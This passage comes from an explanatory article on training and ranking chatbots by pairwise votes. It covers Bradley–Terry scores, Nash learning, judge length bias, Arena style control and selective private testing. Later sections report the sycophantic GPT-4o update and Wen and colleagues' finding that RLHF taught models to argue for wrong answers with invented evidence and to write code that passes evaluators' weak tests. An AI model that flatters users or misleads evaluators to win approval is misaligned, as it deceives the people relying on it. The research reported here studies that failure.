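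0.3 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.5.

No policy can guarantee a win rate above half, because an opponent could copy it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy can guarantee half by always giving the top-scoring answer.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to show that training on scores can also be unstable. If group 1 grew to 40% of users and the other groups shrank to 30% each, A would have the highest score, and the policy would switch from always answering C to always answering A, though a KL penalty would make the switch less abrupt. The mixture that guarantees a win rate of at least half would change gradually, to 40% A, 20% B and 40% C. Munos and colleagues think the mixture suits a diverse population better, but each user still gets one answer at a time, and it may be the one they like least.

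Scores can also fail without a cycle, as they did for the steady, erratic and strong chatbots. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), scores fit exactly if and only if the log-odds around every loop of comparisons add up to zero. In the example with three groups, they add up to 2.09.

### How far real votes depart from a single score

Xing tested this condition on 15,001 Arena votes between 74 pairs of chatbots. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Chance alone would leave 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty, so the departure from the condition is probably real, but it is small. After a correction for noise, using the best-fitting scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, roughly what a forecaster loses by giving each side a 50% chance when one side wins 52% of the time.

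Xing attributes this to voters' limited attention. A large difference in quality that is hard to spot produces a nearly even vote, so it looks like a small difference. If some differences are easier to spot than others, the log-odds are no longer additive. The votes are consistent with this explanation, and the departure from additivity was largest for coding prompts, where errors take effort to find. But pooling votes from different people and prompts can produce the same pattern.

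Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between related chatbots are more lopsided than their ratings predict. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. One plausible reason is that related chatbots differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently, while a choice between unlike chatbots depends more on taste.

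A developer comparing a new version with the old one should therefore collect direct votes between them. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 of these votes were typically enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. More direct votes would make the estimate more precise, but when the votes were spread over other opponents, it stayed about 2.5 points off however many there were.

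The departure hardly matters for a leaderboard, since correcting for it moved no chatbot by more than eight rating points. Bakshi and colleagues also tested more flexible models, including one that can represent cycles. These predicted held-out votes at most 0.02% better than Bradley–Terry scores, and did worse on pairs of chatbots whose votes were left out of training. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that in an older set of Arena votes, GPT-4 beat every other selected chatbot more than half the time, so there was a clear winner even though the rest did not fit a strict order.

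Automated judges produce cycles on individual prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of three chatbots at a time. It gave inconsistent verdicts, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, on 4% to 8% of prompts, depending on the chatbots. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. With GPT-4-Turbo, inconsistency was worst when all three chatbots were about equally good. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2% for labels from GPT-4o. In both papers, asking a judge to reason before its verdict made inconsistency more common.

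When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts, they found no cycle among 20 chatbots, but the averages still didn't fit a single score exactly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, yet GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. Gaps like this can reorder chatbots of similar strength. On average, only 61% of chatbots kept the same position between two rankings that used different opponents.

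Cycles between whole chatbots are therefore probably too small to explain a win rate that stays flat while the reward climbs. Cycles between answers to the same prompt could be more common, because averaging over prompts would hide them. A policy has to choose between such answers in training. Arena's votes can't show whether these cycles are more common for human judges, because people there rarely judge the same prompt twice.

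### Average utility when users differ

Disagreement between users can do damage without any cycle. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much benefit users lose on average when a developer trains on their pooled votes. Each user gets some utility between 0 and 1 from each answer, and votes according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(s × (utility of A − utility of B)).

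The number s measures how sharply votes respond to utility. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The distortion of a training method is the worst case, over all possible populations of users, of this ratio:

highest average utility any allowed policy could give / average utility the trained policy gives.

A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy for the average user. In the following example, s is 5.

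| Users | Share | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Majority | 81% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |
| Average | | 0.190 | 0.081 | 49.5% |

Answer A gives the average user more than twice as much utility as answer B, but loses slightly more than half its comparisons with B. A policy that always answers B therefore has a higher win rate and lower average utility than one that always answers A. The minority who prefer A care ten times as much as the majority who prefer B, but the win rate doesn't reflect this, because a user can choose an answer at most 100% of the time, however strongly they prefer it.

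Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/4) / (σ(s) − ½),

however many users take part. At s = 5 this is 2.5, and for large s it is about s/2. Nash learning, which trains a policy to do as well as possible against its toughest opponent, achieves exactly this limit.

RLHF and DPO have the same distortion in this analysis, and it is worse. Without a constraint on how far the policy can move from the reference model, their distortion is at least about s when s is large. It is at most the square of the unavoidable limit, and that square is 6.4 at s = 5. With a KL constraint, their distortion can grow exponentially in s.

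A case with three answers shows why. Suppose 97% of users get a utility of 1 from answer C, 0.2 from A and nothing from B, while the other 3% get 1 from B and nothing from the others. With s at 5, A wins 3.2% of its comparisons with C, and B wins 3.6%. If nearly all the preference data are comparisons with C, the reward model scores B above A. Suppose also that the reference model gives A and B half the time each and almost never gives C, so the KL limit allows any mix of A and B but almost no C. RLHF then moves the policy to B, which has an average utility of 0.03, even though A's is 0.19.

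Nash learning avoids the mistake because it uses the direct comparison between A and B, which A wins 71% of the time. Its guarantee has a short proof. For any policy and opponent, Gölz and colleagues show that

win rate − ½ ≤ (s/4) × policy's average utility − (σ(s) − ½) × opponent's average utility.

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every policy the KL limit allows, including the one that gives users the most utility, so the left side is at least zero. Rearranging the right side then gives the limit above.

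This guarantee concerns average utility in the worst case. It doesn't mean that a typical RLHF policy serves users badly, or that a Nash policy would win more votes against a rival company's chatbot. The distortion of a real chatbot is also unknown, because nobody can observe the utilities directly.

Gölz and colleagues extend the argument to Arena, whose ratings come from the same kind of fit. The top-rated chatbot may not be the one that benefits users most on average, and the ranking can depend on which pairs are compared most often. They worry about this because Arena shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others. Arena gives less weight to votes from frequent pairings, which should help.

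### A model that reads both answers

To train on comparisons directly, a developer first replaces the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, then training it on human preference data. Because a pairwise model doesn't score each answer separately, it can represent cyclic preferences.

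A pairwise model can also be less sensitive to the choice of training pairs. A reward model has to summarise all of an answer's comparisons in one score, so the score depends on which other answers it was compared with, as it did for A and B above. A pairwise model can learn each comparison separately, though it still has to generalise to answers outside its training data.

The drawback is that pairwise models need more compute. A reward model can rank 16 answers by scoring each one once, while a pairwise model has to compare 120 pairs. The pairwise model may also be biased towards whichever answer comes first, and checking both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

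Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a cheaper design that reads each answer once but gives it several numbers. In the simplest version, each answer gets two numbers, a and b, and

log-odds that answer 1 beats answer 2 = a₁ × b₂ − b₁ × a₂.

The formula reduces to a₁ − a₂, the Bradley–Terry model, when b is 1 for every answer. Letting b vary also allows cycles. For example, if three answers are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time.

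This model predicted every comparison correctly on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63% correctly. It raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter language model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The advantage on ordinary preference data seems to shrink as the underlying model improves.

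### Training as a game

With a pairwise model there is no score to maximise, so the developer needs another goal. Munos and colleagues choose the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

maximise over policies: the lowest win rate against any opponent.

This describes a game between two players, each choosing a policy to beat the other's. The policies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing theirs, so the method is called Nash learning from human feedback. In the example with three groups, the equilibrium is the mixture of 30% A, 40% B and 30% C.

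Training a policy against its own latest version may never settle. A policy that mostly answers A would learn to answer C, then B, then A again. The main algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, deals with this by holding the opponent back:

1. The policy writes an answer to a prompt.
2. An opponent, which is a blend of the current policy and the reference model, writes another.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that the policy's answer wins.
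4. The algorithm uses that probability as the reward in a policy-gradient step, with a KL penalty.

Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game when the policy has a separate adjustable probability for every answer. A language model doesn't meet that condition, so the proof can guide its training but doesn't guarantee convergence.

Later variants change the opponent or the rules. In some, the policy simply competes with its own current answers. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization, which looks more like a leaderboard because it uses many opponents at once. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the two policies move in turn instead of at the same time. The paper notes that when no answer has majority support, a Nash policy has to randomise even without a KL penalty.

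Training a policy with any of these methods is harder than training it with a fixed reward. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the training data must cover both the answers that look promising for the policy and those that a changing opponent might give.

### Win rates after Nash-style training

In the experiments by Munos and colleagues, policies summarised Reddit posts and a language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the summaries. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, reports that one version of Nash-MD beat the same model trained by RLHF, the standard method, in 59.8% of comparisons. The two pipelines used different preference models and different training goals, so the result doesn't show which difference helped. The experiments didn't include any outside chatbots.

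Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the preference model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with each of two methods, SPPO and GPO, using either Bradley–Terry scores or their own preference model, which gives each answer several numbers. Both methods raise the probability of answers that do well against the policy's other answers, but SPPO measures success by win probability and GPO by log-odds. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge.

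| Preference model size and training method | One score: raw | One score: length-adjusted | Several numbers: raw | Several numbers: length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 36.1% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 42.2% | 48.3% | 37.7% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 42.6% | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 40.4% | 41.5% | 39.0% |

The more flexible model raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-adjusted win rate every time. It also led to longer answers, averaging up to 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 under the equivalent Bradley–Terry model. The extra wins may therefore come from length, and the experiment gives no good evidence that representing cycles produced better answers.

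Results from other papers don't favour Nash methods either. INPO, a self-play method with a pairwise preference model, gave a Llama-3-8B model a length-adjusted win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO, a relative of DPO that assumes ordinary scores, reached 44.7% starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had more training. The online DPO runs by Lanchantin and colleagues reached 83.1% on the same benchmark. These runs differ in their starting models and data, so we can't use them to rank the methods, but a developer evidently doesn't need a Nash method to get a high win rate.

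### Training against a stronger outside chatbot

Most of these methods compare the policy's answers with others from the same policy or its reference model. A developer who wants to beat a rival could add the rival's answers to the training comparisons. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o's answers in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, using the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset and colleagues, 2024).

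In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote five answers to every prompt and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6. The researchers paired answers rated at least 5 with answers rated at least two points lower, or one point lower when the policy's own answer had beaten GPT-4o's. They trained the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss and started the next round from the resulting model. The win rates below are adjusted for length and use GPT-4o as the judge.

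| Chatbot | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 49.6% |
| The same model after offline DPO | 37.0% | 66.4% |
| The same model after three rounds with GPT-4o | 45.3% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% | 55.2% |

The trained policy still lost to GPT-4o more often than it won, but it closed most of the gap and scored higher than a model almost nine times its size. The win rate of a smaller chatbot, Mistral 7B, against GPT-4o rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

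Including GPT-4o's answers in the training comparisons seems to have helped, as long as they could lose some of those comparisons. In a separate set of runs, the full procedure scored 43.9% against GPT-4o, while always treating GPT-4o's answer as the winner gave 35.2%. Variants that left out GPT-4o's answers, left out pairs from earlier rounds, or kept only pairs that GPT-4o's answers had won scored 6 to 10 points below the full procedure.

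These gains may be overstated, because GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, rated all of them, judged the final test and was one of the opponents. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the answers instead, the policy kept 62% of its gain against GPT-4o and 45% of its gain against GPT-4-0613. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, in 2024, and GPT-4o now ranks far below the top chatbots on Arena.

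The experiment also provides little evidence about cyclic preferences, because GPT-4o gave each answer a single rating, and such ratings cannot form a cycle. The practical algorithm runs DPO on newly generated answers with carefully chosen pairs, and it lacks the theoretical method's guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may matter as much as the choice of method. Tsai and colleagues found incidentally that switching between two learning rates changed win rates against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points.

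### The objective and the optimiser

Zhang and Ranganath found that no version of the win-rate objective consistently did best. They trained Pythia-2.8B on two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and OpenAssistant. For each dataset, they built a judge model and used it both to relabel all the preferences and to measure the final win rate over the starting model, so they knew the true preferences exactly.

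They then used PPO to train policies to maximise the average win probability, its logarithm or its log-odds. The preferences came from a Bradley–Terry reward model, a pairwise model, or the judge itself, which made no errors by definition. Combining these options with four strengths of KL penalty gave 36 settings for each dataset. Each average in the table covers the published win rates from 12 settings.

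| Source of preferences in training | Anthropic: average | Anthropic: best | OpenAssistant: average | OpenAssistant: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 55.9% | 70.5% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Pairwise model | 57.8% | 69.9% | 58.2% | 65.1% |
| Perfect judge | 51.7% | 68.4% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

On average, the policies with access to the perfect judge did worst on both datasets. The pairwise model brought no clear benefit either. On the Anthropic data, it predicted preferences more accurately than the reward model (85.2% versus 81.4%), but its best policy was no better than the reward model's.

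Maximising the logarithm of the win probability gave the lowest average win rate on the Anthropic data, 46.2%, and the highest on OpenAssistant, 59.7%. Maximising the win rate itself averaged 62.2% on the Anthropic data and 57.1% on OpenAssistant. The ranking of SPPO and GPO was also inconsistent in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, with GPO ahead when they used the 2B preference models and behind when they used the 8B ones.

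Lower training loss, taken as a sign that the optimisation had worked, was associated with a higher win rate. An association this strong would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.0001), while neither the source of preferences nor the strength of the penalty had a detectable relationship with the win rate. Training loss is a rough measure, because losses under different objectives aren't on the same scale. But 19 of the 72 settings produced a policy that lost to the model it started from, which is hard to attribute to the objective, because other runs with the same objective won easily.

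Zhang and Ranganath used one small model, and the opponent in training was always the starting model. Their experiments therefore test training on win rate, not the search for a Nash equilibrium. In that search the opponent changes during training, which probably makes optimisation even harder. For methods that train on win rate, including RLHF, Zhang and Ranganath recommend repeating training with several random seeds, because a single run may fail for reasons unrelated to the objective.

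## What votes and automated judges reward

Training that raises a win rate makes a better chatbot only if the judges choose better answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish what developers want, such as a correct answer, from the ratings people give in a few minutes and from the reward model that imitates those ratings. A leaderboard's win rate is also a proxy for what developers want, because it comes from quick human judgements. It can rise without the answers improving, and it can miss a real improvement.

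Suppose training makes a chatbot's answers more accurate but shorter. Paid annotators who check facts and ignore length prefer the new answers by 0.5 log-odds, so they choose the new version over the old one 62% of the time. Visitors to a voting site value the accuracy just as much but dislike the brevity equally strongly, so their votes split evenly. The new version would therefore score higher on a reward model trained on the annotators' choices, but not on the site's leaderboard.

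A judge can also hide a problem if it shares the reward model's bias. If training only makes the answers longer, and both the reward model and the judge score the longer answers half a point higher, the reward rises and the win rate reaches 62%, although the answers are no more useful.

### Different judges, different tastes

Arena's voters don't represent everyone who uses chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes them as leaning towards developers, which may explain why so many of their prompts are puzzles and mathematics problems. One set of 33,000 conversations released by Arena contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which kept out long documents. A company whose customers mostly ask about long contracts could therefore improve its chatbot for them without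 raising its Arena score.

Automated judges have their own biases, including a bias towards their own answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had three language models judge the same chatbots against GPT-4 Turbo. Each row below gives the chatbots' length-adjusted win rates under one judge.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
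|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large gave itself a win rate 13 to 17 points higher than the other two judges gave it. Much of that gap was general leniency, because it also rated GPT-3.5 Turbo 10 to 12 points higher than they did. All three judges ranked the chatbots in the same order, but these chatbots were far apart in quality. If two chatbots were close in quality, a few points of self-preference could change which one ranks higher.

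The risk is greater when the judge and the reward model were trained on the same people's preferences. AutoEval, the judge that Arena trained on its users' votes, would be a poor check on a chatbot trained to score well with a reward model built from those votes. The judge and the reward model would probably have learned the same weaknesses.

### Holding length fixed

The preference for longer answers is the easiest of these tastes to measure. Frick and colleagues found that Arena's voters tend to prefer the longer answer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. Dubois and colleagues found that adding one instruction, either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, can move a chatbot's win rate there by tens of points.

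| Chatbot | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

Merely by asking for detail, one could make GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64% of the time. The controlled columns come from a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It models the judge's choice on each prompt as

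log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term,

where

length term = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences).

The model term measures how good the chatbot is compared with its opponent. The instruction term allows for some prompts being harder than others. The number φ measures how much the judge's choices depend on length for that chatbot. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, doubling an already long answer adds little. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over the 805 prompts.

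In a hypothetical example, a prompt has an instruction term of zero, the chatbot's model term is −0.2, φ is 0.8, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than its opponent's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the log-odds are −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.41, which is a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2 and the chance is 45%, so the chatbot was ahead only because its answer was longer.

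On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, correcting for answer length caused the biggest falls in rank among open-source models that had gone through RLHF. One Mistral model, tuned with DPO and a preference model called PairRM, wrote answers about 28% longer than the opponent's, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Dubois and colleagues think the open models may have exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

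The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots. Arena's voters also like long answers, so the closer match suggests that the automated judge likes them even more. With so few chatbots, the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

A regression can separate the effect of length from that of quality only if answer lengths vary enough. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this requires every chatbot to give some long answers and some short ones, which AlpacaEval does not check. If a chatbot's answers are nearly always longer than its opponent's, its length-controlled win rate is partly guesswork.

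The length correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good answers about as long as the opponent's. A simple version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

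### Style control on Arena

In August 2024 Arena's researchers applied the same idea to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry fit that produces the ratings:

log-odds that A beats B = rating of A − rating of B + style effects.

They controlled for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. They divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

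Length had by far the largest effect. With style held fixed, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first.

Arena later extended the analysis to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify how positive each answer sounded. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

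None of this proves that style caused the votes. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right, so correcting for length can remove credit for real quality as well as for padding. Li and colleagues recognise this and say that randomised trials would be needed to separate the effects of style and quality. A style-controlled rating is best read as an estimate of how a chatbot would do without voters' usual response to length and formatting. Some users want headings, and the uncorrected rating may be more useful to them.

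Arena has kept changing its corrections. In August 2025 it found that style affected votes differently when chatbots searched the web, and made ratings without style control the default for search. In May 2026 it added two corrections for the battles it inserts into one-on-one chats, where voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose chatbot they had just been using.

### Llama 4 Maverick

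When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put that version in second place. The downloadable version was a different model, and it ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The site published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, whose answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made clear that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation, that the company had trained on test sets.

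Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, while the released version ranked 32nd. Much of the difference must therefore come from things the style terms did not cover, such as tone or content. The ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, because many chatbots had nearly equal scores. Nobody showed that the experimental version was worse at helping people, so the episode is weak evidence that votes reward bad answers. It is much stronger evidence that a company can gain many places by tuning a chatbot for voters, and that a rating is a poor guide to any version except the one people voted on.

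### Private testing and selective reporting

Maverick's experimental version was one of many variants. Singh and colleagues identified 27 that Meta had tested privately on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had tested 10 in early 2025. A company could test several variants under false names, see how each scored, and publish only the best result.

Submitting several variants of a chatbot and keeping the highest-rated one is best-of-n with Arena's voters in place of the reward model. Even if the variants are identical, chance will make the highest rating too high. Suppose a company submits ten copies of one chatbot and each gets 1,000 votes, so that chance gives their ratings a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be 17 points above the chatbot's true level.

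Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other chatbots between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine chatbots between them.

Their other main charge was that companies received unequal amounts of data. Companies see the prompts that Arena sends to their models, and the critics estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To test how much such data helps, they fine-tuned a 7B model on three data mixtures and measured its win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

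| Share of Arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. The gain was narrow, since the win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score slipped slightly. But practice on users' conversations should help a chatbot answer users' questions, not teach it the facts that MMLU tests. A set of everyday requests from people who don't use Arena would have been a better check for overfitting than MMLU.

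LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the charges. It says LMArena's policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Open models, counting those with only their weights released, made up 40.9% of the leaderboard. ArenaHard uses no human votes, so a gain on it may not carry over to Arena.

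LMArena also rejected Singh and colleagues' estimate of how much private testing raises a chatbot's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, and its simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. That is much more plausible, but 11 points is not trivial, since only seven points separated the top two chatbots on the text leaderboard in November 2026.

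LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. They did, which is why publishing only the higher score is misleading, since the difference between the scores is luck. Singh and colleagues also have an interest, since many of them work at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely. But picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to inflate the result, regardless of either side's interests.

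LMArena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This holds if "better" means "preferred by Arena's voters". Collecting fresh votes on the chosen variant removes the luck from its score, but doesn't show whether the company chose it for its accuracy or its use of emojis.

Arena has since changed its rules. Since September 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked the model's score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes. Arena says it also now shows the range of ranks that each model's margin of error allows. The table compares Singh and colleagues' recommendations with Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

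| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives the scores of unreleased models privately to the developer, who may withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private variants, for instance to three at a time | Developers may test several, within the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
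| Choose pairings to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list records them |

The policy is stricter about cases like Maverick's, where the tested and released models differed, than about selective testing. A developer that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the two models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. But a developer can still test many variants and release the one that voters like best, and up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model.

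### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's tests.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once. It added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

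Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. None of the automated tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' apparent approval and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. Within two days of the full rollout, OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions, and it then restored the old version.

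OpenAI published no figures from the user trial, so we don't know how strongly people preferred the update. The company first explained, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This weakness is acute in head-to-head votes because voters judge a reply within minutes of reading it. Encouragement to leave a job may feel helpful at that point, and the vote doesn't reflect how the decision turned out.

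OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good.

### Wrong answers that convince people

The GPT-4o case lacks a measure of how good the answers really were. Wen and colleagues had one because they used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a chatbot read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

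They trained two 7B models with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's assessments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests of each program, which imitated how their evaluators checked code.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how their judgements on 250 questions per task changed during training.

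| Task and reward | Answers approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on similar arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The chatbots' actual correctness hardly changed. In the second row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

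On the questions, the trained chatbot argued more consistently for wrong choices and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained chatbot's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its evaluator could see at once that it was wrong.

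Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained chatbot's programs and wrote more tests, so they had not simply stopped trying. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the chatbot was trained. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the chatbots became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The fault therefore lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

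These evaluators judged one answer at a time, so the experiment did not measure a win rate. Still, someone choosing between two wrong answers, one with an obvious flaw and one with a plausible argument, will usually pick the plausible one, so a chatbot that learned to write such arguments would climb a leaderboard without getting more questions right. The experiment used small models and tight time limits, and people with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. But most Arena voters probably spend less than three minutes checking an answer, and they are not paid for accuracy.

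### Why votes are still worth having

The usual alternative to votes is a fixed test with an answer key. Such a test can leak into training data, and most of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer. On Arena, people bring their own questions, so the test changes with their needs without anyone having to write new questions. Singh and colleagues found that between April 2023 and January 2025, prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% to 43.5% of the total, and the share of mathematics and coding also rose.

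In the same research, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Arena has since strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which discards about 10% of votes. In September 2025 it also began to remove votes from people whose choices looked arbitrary.

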